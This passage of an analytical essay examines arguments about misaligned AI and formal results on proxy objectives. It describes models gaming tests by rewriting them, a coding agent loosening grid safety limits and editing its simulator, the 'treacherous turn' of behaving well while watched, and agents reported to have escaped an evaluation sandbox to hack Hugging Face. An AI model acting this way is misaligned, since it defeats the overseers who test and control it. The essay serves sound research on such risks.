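Pinker's own account of intelligence supports this reply. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, quotes him as writing that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". Pinker concluded that there is no reason to expect a clever machine to seek domination, but if goals are separate from intelligence, more intelligence won't repair a bad goal either.

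Designers could make "do what I mean" part of the objective, as Loosemore's checking code does, but they would have to write this instruction before the system understands them well enough to help. They would also need to measure what people mean, for example by asking them or having them rate the result, and any such measure is another proxy. Human judges had approved the simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera. Designers can't have people check every action either, because an assistant that asked permission for each step would be little use. Someone has to decide which actions need checking, and may leave one out.

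A good check may still be possible. Loosemore correctly pointed out that the scenario's defenders had claimed that even engineers who tried could not keep such a system true to its purpose, so they could not dismiss his fix by saying that nobody might bother with it. Understanding alone won't make a system safe. Designers must also get the system to act on what it understands, and whether they can is a practical question that the scenario leaves open.

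### What language models change

Loosemore believed his opponents were imagining the wrong kind of machine, a logical system that reasons from explicit goal statements. He favoured designs in which a great many weak constraints settle together, as he thought they do in the human brain. He expected these designs to be inherently stable, and he expected logical systems never to reach human intelligence.

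Language models are neural networks, which are much closer to the design he favoured, and they usually interpret requests as people intend them. If someone asks one for the quickest way to the airport, it won't suggest driving along the pavement, though no programmer wrote a rule about pavements. The assumption in many early versions of the argument, that designers would have to spell out human wishes in code and would miss some of them, no longer holds.

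However, developers still train these models towards scores. Once a model has learned from a large body of text, they commonly use reinforcement learning, where the reward may be a person's rating or the number of tests that a piece of software passes. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. According to the host's summary of Christiano's (2026) lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he now argues that current training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

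For example, a programmer may ask for a working program from a model whose training rewarded it for passing tests. The model may accurately represent that the programmer wants the program to work, yet still rewrite the tests so that a broken program passes, if similar behavior earned reward during training. The misspecified objective is then the developer's training score, even though the user's request may have been clear.

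This kind of fault is harder to inspect. The reply to Loosemore was easiest to follow for a system with an explicit utility function, because a programmer could read the function and see what it omitted. Nobody can read a language model's objective that way, so researchers have to test whether a model acts on what it understands. They have begun to measure how often current models exploit the way they are scored.

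Better understanding also lets developers use a second model to check whether a proposed action fits what the user meant, which is close to Loosemore's checking code. The second model can be fooled, as the people watching the simulated hand were, but it could catch a fake gas leak that a count of minutes would miss. Language models have thus weakened the claim that people can't convey what they want. It is still unclear whether training produces systems that act on what people want when something else scores better.

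### Good behaviour in tests

The blogger Alexander Kruel objected to the claim that narrow and general AI fail in different ways. Faulty ordinary software tends to crash, freeze or stop, and a faulty self-driving car usually halts or goes into a safe mode. The general AI in the argument is supposed to keep all its abilities and go wrong only in what it does with them. Tools improve by doing more of what their makers intend, and Kruel saw no reason why generality should reverse that trend.

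In support, he argued that a system no better than people at avoiding errors would not be capable enough to threaten humanity. He added that to build one that was better, designers would first have to become far better at avoiding errors themselves, and that designers with that skill would not destroy humanity by mistake.

Narrow systems have not generally failed in the way Kruel describes. The boat-racing program worked very well and outscored human players. Knight's router sent millions of orders without crashing, and Knight would have lost far less if it had crashed. Kruel's argument about error also assumes that designers understand each ability they create. In machine learning, designers set a score and training finds a way to raise it. Layzell ended up with a radio he had neither wanted nor designed. People can therefore get better at building competent systems without getting equally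 good at specifying what those systems should do.

Kruel's view is more convincing as a claim about products. Companies test what they sell, customers complain, and engineers correct the faults that somebody notices. Suppose testers catch the assistant reporting a fake gas leak and train it to stop. It may learn never to deceive the police, or only to avoid deceiving them in situations that resemble the test, and another test of the same kind won't show which.

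In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version, which he called the "treacherous turn". While a system with the wrong objective is weak, it may serve that objective best by behaving well, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough to stop them, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. Its behaviour may therefore improve as it becomes more capable, until it turns on them. Bostrom warned that people might see smarter systems prove safer for years and wrongly conclude that even smarter ones would be safer still.

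In an invented example, 100 out of 1,000 systems have a dangerous fault, and the 900 sound ones always pass a test. If the faulty systems are weak, they reveal the fault and only 10 of them pass, so the chance that a system that passed is faulty is 10 in 910, or about 1%. If the faulty systems are competent enough to recognise the test, and 95 of them pass, more systems pass overall but a pass is much weaker evidence that a system is sound. The chance that a system that passed is faulty is then 95 in 995, or about 9.5%, which is hardly lower than the 10% before the test.

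In Bostrom's scenario, the system must have an objective that extends beyond the test, know that people are watching, and keep up the deception for as long as they watch. A system only moderately skilled at this would probably get caught, so the scenario is most worrying if ability jumps suddenly.

Good behaviour in tests can be a poor guide to later behaviour even without deception. An assistant tested without a telephone can't report a gas leak, whatever its objective, so its clean record doesn't show what it will do once somebody connects it to a telephone line. Careful testers make this problem worse, because they remove the opportunities for harm that users later provide. This argument against relying on past good behaviour is much stronger than the one from deception, since it depends only on a difference between the test and the place of use.

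### Two senses of intelligence

Pinker has also doubted whether "general intelligence" means anything. In a passage quoted in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, he argues that a strategy is intelligent only in relation to a goal and an environment. A basketball play that is clever if you want to win is stupid if you want to lose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that progress will bring only "better and better gadgets". Nintil replies that there is nothing mysterious about generality, which is just the ability to reach many different goals, whichever ones somebody sets. People are more general than parrots in this sense.

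The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that general intelligence is a meaningful idea but think that the argument for catastrophe confuses it with something else. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives their version of the argument:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
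2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The second premise is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*. Müller and Cannon say it concerns *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to whatever goal one has. The first premise concerns *general intelligence*, a set of abilities that match or exceed those of people in every relevant respect. Those abilities include ethical reasoning, so a system that had them could consider whether its goal was worth pursuing, and might give it up. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow, and Müller and Cannon found no way to repair the argument by using one meaning throughout.

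Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. People who fear such machines readily imagine it deciding to rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or to kill everyone because that would improve its chances, but they don't imagine it deciding that killing everyone is bad or that it is better to keep a promise. Müller and Cannon find this line arbitrary, and ask why a machine that can work out everything relevant to winning can't see the relevance of reflecting on its goals.

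Müller and Cannon consider four answers that a defender might give. The machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, might be able to but never do so, might reflect on them but never revise them, or might revise them but not act on the result. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, rejects the first answer because a superintelligent system can by definition think about anything that people can. He rejects the last because he defines a machine's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. He considers how often a machine would reflect on its final goals an open question, but his main claim is that reflection would rarely lead it to change them.

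For example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips. Keeping its present goal will almost always produce more of them, so it would keep that goal. Häggström allows for exceptions that resemble bargains. A stronger machine might threaten to smash the paperclip maker and destroy any paperclips it found, but offer to create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maker switched to preserving ecosystems. The maker would agree because switching would result in more paperclips.

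Häggström's answer about the Go machine depends on the difference between considering a statement and accepting it. A more intelligent system is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because the statement is false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then "killing everyone is bad" is also false when the killing doesn't change the number of wins, and the machine's intelligence would keep it from accepting that claim. If "bad" instead has a meaning that doesn't depend on the machine's goal, such as "reduces pleasure or increases suffering", the machine might agree that killing everyone is bad, but it would need some further reason to care about that when choosing its next move.

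Häggström grants that *moral realism*, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone's goals are, leaves the question partly open. If moral facts exist, and if recognizing them leads every sufficiently intelligent mind to act on them, then a sufficiently competent AI would be safe. Philosophers have long disputed both conditions, and it would be rash to rely on them when deciding what to build.

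Häggström's reply answers the charge that the argument is invalid, but part of it is true by definition. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a brilliant machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. That is consistent, but it doesn't establish whether real systems will have fixed final goals. Current language models take on new goals whenever a user gives them a new task, and further training can change how they behave. The argument about narrow and general AI requires only instrumental intelligence, which is what competence means, so it avoids the confusion that Müller and Cannon describe. Their question about the Go machine then reduces to Loosemore's question of whether a system will act on what it understands.

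### Capability and power

Müller and Cannon did not dispute the claim that people could not control a superintelligent system. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, did so in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so does not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

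Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that safety depends on power, the ability to change one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. On this view, a capable system leads to disaster only if it gains a great deal of power and people then lose control of it. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that the system will gain this power, so they concentrate on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent it from gaining the power. Their approach resembles Lanier's advice to control the actuator, but it covers bank cards and e-mail accounts as well as drones.

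Many of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor propose come from ordinary engineering and computer security. *Least privilege* means giving a program only the access that its task requires. A *circuit breaker* stops the program when some measurement crosses a limit, and a *fail-safe* puts it into a safe state when it malfunctions. Designers can also make actions reversible, or have a simple, reliable system oversee a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect that people would either start approving automatically or lose business to a less careful competitor.

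Under such rules, the airport assistant might be able to read maps, spend up to $100 on a taxi, and propose calendar changes that take effect after ten minutes. It would have no telephone, so even if its objective were as bad as before, it could not report a gas leak. Such limits help only if they can stop the program, and Knight's limits could not.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to weed out dangerous designs before they can do serious harm. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally and broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Nobody would put it in charge of a factory, because systems have to do well at minor jobs before people trust them with major ones. They expect agents that pursue one score over a long period, like the boat-racing program, to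 be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. They regard deception as an engineering problem, though an important one, and point out that developers can look for it by studying the inside of a model and by using other AI systems.

Markets and regulators add to the pressure. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was known for caution and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out differently, because it is hard to trace a particular harm to a recommendation algorithm and regulators were slow to act. They leave military AI out of their analysis. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might still show the true risk to be zero. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he still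 expected AI's large effects to take decades, because so many things have to go right between a new capability and its use.

The claim that bad systems will fail earlier tests is the weakest part of this case, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give a counterexample. The health-records company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when Epic validated it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in validation it was partly detecting cases doctors had already found. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to explain why organisations are slow to adopt complex AI for serious decisions. But hospitals had adopted this tool, and its good results in an earlier test were part of the problem.

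Users also keep giving AI agents more access. Narayanan and Kapoor call handing over whole tasks "end-to-end" an "ever-present temptation", but they expect the resulting safety risks to discourage people from going too far. That works when people see the failures. Suppose the invented assistant, which fails on one trip in 10,000, could save five minutes a trip if it had access to the traveller's telephone. Over 1,000 trips the traveller would gain about 83 hours and would probably never see a failure. Most people would grant the access, and later they would probably grant more. As the assistant becomes more reliable, its errors discourage users less, while each addition to its access increases the harm that a rare failure can do.

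For now, visible errors probably still limit how much people entrust to AI in many kinds of work. A user who has to correct an assistant every day is unlikely to give it access to everything. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan, with others, have proposed measuring the reliability of agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. If reliability catches up, this protection will weaken, and people will have to replace it with deliberate limits.

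Narayanan and Kapoor have revised some of their views. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, they distinguished AI's effects on jobs from its misuse. Slow adoption delays the effects on jobs but offers less protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. They argued that society should become more resilient to attacks instead of trying to restrict access to capable models. Slow adoption also offers less protection against an agent that escapes from a test, because the agent can act without waiting for anyone to adopt it.

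That had happened by September. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated during an evaluation, had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast capabilities could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They still hold that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, and that extra money would do more good spent on control than on giving systems better goals. But they say controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem, and they want the law to make companies liable for what their agents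 do.

These are large concessions, because the original case relied on systems earning authority step by step, and OpenAI's agents did their damage during one of the tests meant to come before they were given authority. The distinction between capability and power still holds, since a properly isolated agent could not have reached Hugging Face however capable it was. Limiting a system's power separately from its capability is good advice for developers, but the forecast that companies would do this without being forced to has done badly.

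Kapoor and Narayanan claim one successful prediction, that trouble would appear gradually. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and poor at hiding their tracks. This is evidence against a sudden treacherous turn, at least so far. But the same pattern would appear if agents were slowly getting better at concealment, because people catch the clumsy ones first. In that case, early failures give a useful warning only if developers improve their controls faster than agents improve at evading them.

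## Mathematical results on strong pursuit of a wrong objective

Nobody yet knows whether real systems will act on a wrong objective when they understand what people meant. Mathematicians can still assume an agent that pursues its objective as hard as it can and work out what happens to everything the objective omits. Russell claimed that such an agent will often push the omitted things to extreme values. A small example shows why he may be right, and why an extreme value isn't always a disaster.

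### An objective with one thing missing

Suppose that a town has 10 units of water a day. Farms get *a* units, households get *b*, and *a* + *b* can't exceed 10. The value of the arrangement to the townspeople is

*U* = ln *a* + ln *b*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling either supply always adds the same amount to *U*, so an extra unit matters most to whoever has least. As either supply approaches zero, *U* falls without limit. The town puts a program in charge of the valves, and the program's objective counts only *a*.

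| Stage | Farms (*a*) | Households (*b*) | Value to the town (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 6 units unused | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| Farms have all the unused water | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| Farms have half the households' water too | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Farms have nearly everything | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

The program's score rises at every stage. The townspeople gain at first, because the program puts idle water to use, but start to lose when it takes water from households. Once farms have more than about 9.58 units, the town is worse off than if it had never switched the program on. The objective is equally wrong in every row, and only how far the program pursues it changes, so a weak program that stalled at 8 units would have looked like a success.

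The harm depends on the formula for *U*. If *U* were √*a* + √*b*, it would rise from 2.83 to 3.16 even though households would end with no water. The best division, 5 units each, would give 4.47. The harm also depends on how far the omitted quantity can fall. With the original formula and a valve that always leaves households 1 unit, *U* would end at 2.20, well above its starting value. In both variants the program pushes household water as low as it can go, as Russell expected, but the town ends better off than it began.

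### When the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which strong pursuit of a wrong objective ends badly. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that increases with only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. The robot then changes the world, within what is physically possible, until the proxy is as high as it can get.

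Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is a version of Russell's claim. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one of them were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. They point out that this result is unsurprising and that the final state may not be bad.

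Their second theorem concerns how far the person's utility can fall. It depends on whether, for every level of value, the possible states worth at least that much form a compact set. Loosely, this means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds, the robot will eventually drive the person's utility below any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If it doesn't hold, there is some proxy that the robot can maximize while the person's utility keeps returning to a tolerable level.

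The condition fails for money in two bank accounts with unlimited overdrafts. If the owner cares only about the total, a program that maximises the first account can move a million dollars out of the second without making the owner any poorer. The condition does hold in many cases where each attribute brings less and less benefit per unit of resource as it grows, as with water and most things people need.

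Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward the recommendation system only for the first two because the others are harder to measure. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then drops, whichever two attributes the designers choose. The example is milder than the theorem, however, because the loss is limited. Total value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best possible total is therefore 20, and a system that optimized only the first two would end at about 14. A site that began above 14 would lose by using the system, but by no more than about 6.

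The theorem holds for any method of optimisation, but it describes only the robot's final state. It doesn't specify how competent a robot must be to get past the peak, and a real system might stall long before that. It also doesn't take breadth of ability into account, since a program that only turns valves meets its conditions as well as a general assistant would. The theorem supports the premise about competence in a limited sense, because when two systems share an incomplete objective of this kind, the one that can pursue it further may do harm that the other never does.

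### Holding things still and changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed two remedies. One is to forbid the robot from changing anything that its objective omits. In the town, the program would have to leave households with their 2 units, so it would stop at 8 units for farms, the highest value in the table. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. This remedy is difficult to apply because the robot must leave alone everything the designers omitted, and they omitted those things because they could not list them all. Researchers have tried penalising any large change to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

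The other remedy is for the person to check the world at regular intervals and then change the objective or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a sufficiently wasteful robot could ruin an omitted attribute before the first check for a tiny gain in a counted one, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it takes from omitted attributes only as much as it needs for the counted ones.

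Under that assumption, the person should reward the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. When farms have 8 units of water and households have 2, another unit is worth about 1/8 to the farms and 1/2 to the households, so the town should switch the program to an objective that counts only household water. This objective is as incomplete as the old one, but pursuing it improves the allocation until each side has 5 units. The town should then switch the program off.

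The method works only if the robot is slow compared with the person. If the program moves 1 unit a day and someone checks every evening, the town can stop it at 5 and 5. A program that moved 7.9 units a day would leave the farms with 0.1 units by the first evening, and the value would be −0.01 again. Wiener also worried about machines that act faster than people can follow. The robot must also leave people free to change its objective, which the model assumes.

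Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the robot changes only the attributes in its current objective, and the person keeps choosing the ones that matter most and least, the world converges on the best possible state. But this result depends on the assumptions of both remedies.

### Objectives with the wrong weights

An objective can also include every attribute but weight them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that Neth objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered only proxies with missing attributes, when a simplified proxy that responds to every attribute is just as plausible. Cross and colleagues studied such proxies and found that some still lead to bad outcomes.

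In the town's water example, omitting households from the program's objective is ruinous, but getting the weights somewhat wrong does little damage. If the objective gives farms 99 times the weight of households, so that the program maximises 99 ln *a* + ln *b*, it allocates 9.9 units to farms and 0.1 to households. This is the same allocation as in the worst row of the table, even though the objective now includes both. If farms get only twice the weight, the program allocates about 6.7 units to farms and 3.3 to households, which has a value to the town of 3.10, compared with the best possible value of 3.22.

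Cross and colleagues proved that a harmful proxy of this kind exists whenever people would dislike at least one efficient state, meaning a state where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. In their example, a restaurant's program gives weight to both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some weights, it will serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

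They also considered objectives that are correct almost everywhere. A railway junction with two switches has four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A program might score the other three settings exactly as people would but give the crash the highest score. A test that checked settings at random would usually find that the program's scores matched people's, but a program that maximises its score would choose the crash every time. With more switches, a single wrong score is harder to find but just as dangerous.

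These proofs establish that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues make clear that the proofs don't show how likely training is to produce one. The railway objective is odd, since a program that valued every other setting correctly would need some reason to value crashes highly. Cross and colleagues expect that under a strict enough test, the most natural proxies would suit people well. Calculating the actual risk would require knowing which objectives training tends to produce.

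### Why known failures have been harmless

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most known reward hacking is benign and that designers can usually correct it. The paper argues that this will change in complicated environments once systems are capable enough, and that the danger comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence".

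Their results concern *consequentialist* objectives, which score only the outcome, not how the agent brought it about. "Minutes to the terminal" is an example, but an objective that rewards a system for copying people is not. Designers want consequentialist objectives because these let them reward a result, such as a cure for cancer, without knowing how to achieve it.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An *uninformed policy* is a way of behaving that reflects no knowledge of the world or of what people want, such as the output of an untrained neural network. An *uninformed reward* is an objective that reflects no such knowledge, but the agent pursuing it understands the world perfectly. A humanoid robot with an uninformed policy would probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot with an uninformed reward would rearrange the world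 to suit an arbitrary goal, and people might not survive. The *catastrophe threshold* is a level between the values of these two outcomes, and performance below it counts as catastrophic.

The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it makes random changes, little happens, because even getting a change accepted takes skill. Suppose its objective is to minimize power cuts while keeping the software passing regular tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable agent can reduce power cuts by loosening the limits, then alter the simulator so that the software still passes. This improves its score but increases the risk of a huge blackout.

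In this example, the agent is dangerous because it is competent. But the model assumes that ignorant behaviour is harmless, which is false for machines that directly control something dangerous, as MCAS did. Random commands to an aircraft's controls could be as deadly as MCAS's were. The model fits systems that have to get past people or other obstacles before they can do harm.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) replaces the uninformed policy with a better baseline, the world in which nobody deploys the agent. The other end of its scale is a world whose state is unrelated to human preferences. The paper illustrates this with the computer game Minecraft, where a player may spend years building a city out of blocks. A program that filled the map with random blocks would destroy the city, though the player could face something worse, such as a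 city full of buildings they hate. A system is half catastrophic if the result is halfway in value between these two worlds, while a robot that knocks over a vase scores close to zero. Because the scale measures how much of what people have built an agent destroys, it suits the dispute about severity better than a comparison with perfect performance.

### A lower bound on what designers must specify

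The central theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives the minimum amount of information that an objective must contain about people's preferences if a perfect optimiser is to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1 / *p*) × *D*(*V*, *q*)

Here *V* is the catastrophe threshold, on a scale where 1 is the best outcome. The baseline term *q* is the value that a perfect optimiser achieves with an uninformed reward, plus half the standard deviation of that value. The *attainability* of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

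*D*(*V*, *q*) = *V* log₂(*V*/*q*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *q*))

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, the KL factor is about 2.3 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, the bound is about 2.3 million bits.

In a simplified case of the proof, every possible outcome falls at random into one of a million boxes, and 1% of the outcomes in each box are safe. Only the outcomes in one box will be attainable, and the designer must write the objective before learning which box it is. The agent will then choose the attainable outcome that the objective ranks highest. For that outcome to be safe half the time, the objective must raise the chance of a safe choice from 1% to 50%, which takes at least 2.3 bits of information. The objective must do this, on average, for all million boxes, because any of them may be the attainable one. Information about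 one box reveals nothing about the others, so the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits in total.

A traveller would face the same difficulty if they had to write down acceptable trips in advance, minute by minute, without knowing which roads would be open. They would need a long list, since most of the trips on it would turn out to be impossible.

### Is the amount prohibitive?

The figures above don't support Marklund and colleagues' conclusion that designers would need to supply a prohibitive amount of information. The 2.3 million bits come to about 0.3 megabytes, less than many photographs. Collecting them would be harder than storing them, because a person who says which of two outcomes they prefer supplies at most one bit. But a company could pay for a few million such answers. The bound is a minimum, so more might be needed, but it isn't evidence that the task is impossible.

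The conclusion needs a much larger KL factor, and the baseline term would have to be extremely small to produce one:

| Baseline term *q* | KL factor | Bound if attainability is one in a million | Bound if it is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 bits | 0.3 megabytes | 0.3 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 19 bits | 2.4 megabytes | 2.4 gigabytes |
| 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion | 1 terabyte | 1 million terabytes | 1 billion terabytes |

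Marklund and colleagues have cases like the last row in mind. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, since an outcome includes every future prompt, log and piece of data. The agent would need millions or billions of such outcomes as alternatives.

However, describing an outcome in full takes far more information than picking out a safe one. If each outcome took a terabyte to describe and one in a billion were safe, a designer would need only about 30 bits to pick out a safe one. The rest of the terabyte might be timestamps and routine messages that nobody cares about. The KL factor could reach a terabyte only if nearly every detail mattered.

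Safe outcomes could still be very rare. In the Minecraft example, the map has a billion cells, each of which can hold one of 440 kinds of block. Suppose a tolerable city needs particular blocks in just a million of those cells. Picking it out from all possible maps would take about 8.8 million bits, and multiplying by a million for attainability would bring the total into the trillions. Many different cities would be tolerable, which reduces the figure, but nobody knows by how much. The same uncertainty applies to the energy grid. Until someone can estimate how rare safe outcomes are, the theorem's formula can't be used to calculate how difficult the problem is.

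### Independent outcomes and a fixed objective

The bound also assumes that people's preferences about one outcome reveal nothing about their preferences about any other, but real preferences are related. Someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will object to one on Tuesday, and a system can learn this from a single example.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second theorem in which outcomes fall into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the groups are still independent of one another. The formula is the same, except that *p* is now the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that this may hardly help, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable under the same conditions. In the extreme case, the outcomes in a group are attainable either all together or not at all, so the group is no more attainable than any one of them.

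That case seems unrepresentative. An agent can reach a group of outcomes by reaching any one of them, so large groups are usually much more attainable than their members. A traveller can rarely guarantee a particular minute-by-minute journey, but can nearly always arrive by some lawful route. If one group of outcomes has an attainability of 90%, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.6 bits. For the coding agent, "leave the grid as the operators run it" might be such a group. An objective that made the agent do nothing would be useless, but safe and easy to specify. The theorem therefore can't rule out a short safe objective unless every broad group of outcomes is hard to attain.

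The theorem makes a related assumption, that what the agent can bring about is unrelated to what people want. But people have long built fuses, locks and backup systems to make disasters harder to cause than ordinary results. Marklund and colleagues themselves observe in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the present state of the world carries information about human preferences, because people have shaped it. A utility company that keeps its simulator where the coding agent can't edit it makes one bad outcome harder to reach without changing the agent's objective. A very capable agent might get around such barriers, but the theorem doesn't account for them.

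The designer in the theorem must also fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, so the objective has to cover all million boxes. If the designer could wait until the attainable box was known, the objective would need to cover only that one, and the minimum would drop from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system could keep learning what people want while it works, by receiving feedback, asking about doubtful outcomes or observing its surroundings. For example, the coding agent might ask an engineer whether it may loosen the safety limits, and a refusal would settle the question even if nobody had foreseen it.

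The engineer must hear about the plan and understand it before the agent carries it out, and the agent must accept the engineer's answer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell needed similar conditions for their second remedy. Marklund and colleagues do not establish when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

### Perfect optimisers and real systems

Every theorem so far describes an agent that finds the best way to satisfy its objective, or comes arbitrarily close to the best. Marklund and colleagues also assume that the agent knows exactly how its environment responds to every policy, which no existing system does.

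Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI companies produce. But the objective used in training is different from the finished system's behaviour. Companies commonly train a model by reinforcement learning, stop before it has fully optimised its reward, and release it with *frozen parameters*, so it no longer learns from reward. Marklund and colleagues say that such a system does not explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective after release. Some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did, and Marklund and colleagues leave it to future work to establish when frozen systems are safe.

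This is a large gap between the theorem and the language models people use today. A model that learned to rewrite tests during training may keep doing so afterwards, but it may also have learned a collection of habits without relentlessly pursuing any goal. The theorem applies more directly to a system that keeps planning towards a fixed score after release. Experiments have to establish which description fits real models better.

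### Stopping short of the maximum

If the harm comes from pursuing a wrong objective too far, designers could make the system pursue it less. Marklund and colleagues prove a result that supports this approach, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start with a random choice among the best uninformed policies and let the agent move towards policies with higher proxy scores, but penalise it for moving far from the starting point. A parameter λ controls how strongly the agent optimises the proxy. When λ is zero, the agent stays at the starting point, and as λ grows, it comes closer to purely maximising the proxy.

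They prove that however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ give a better result than the uninformed policies do, as long as some of those policies are sometimes better than others. Their proof uses a proxy made of a small fraction of the true reward plus random noise. Under slight pressure, the noise has no effect on average, while the true part improves the result.

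The result is weaker than its name suggests because it guarantees only some improvement, which may be too small to be useful, and only for a suitably chosen proxy. It also doesn't specify which λ the designer should use. In the town, the right stopping point was 8 units, but finding it required knowing how much the households mattered, which the objective had left out.

Jessica Taylor proposed another way to limit optimisation in 2016. Her *quantilizer* chooses at random from, say, the top 1% of available actions instead of always taking the best one. Suppose a railway has 20 switches, which gives about a million settings, and the program's objective wrongly gives the highest score to a setting that causes a crash. A maximiser will choose that setting every time, while a quantilizer that gives every setting in the top 1% an equal chance will choose it about once in 10,500 attempts. The drawback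 is that a quantilizer will also usually miss the best setting. It also offers little protection if many of the top-scoring settings are dangerous. Cross and colleagues recommend research on such designs because they doubt that tests before release can rule out every bad objective.

AI companies already use a milder limit. When they train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines when this works, treating the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. If the error is independent of the true value and *light-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, the penalty works and the true value can grow without limit. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are uncommon but not negligible, some policies earn an arbitrarily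 high proxy reward while being hardly better than the model was before this training. Human height is light-tailed because nobody is a hundred times taller than average, while wealth is heavy-tailed because some people are many thousands of times richer than average.

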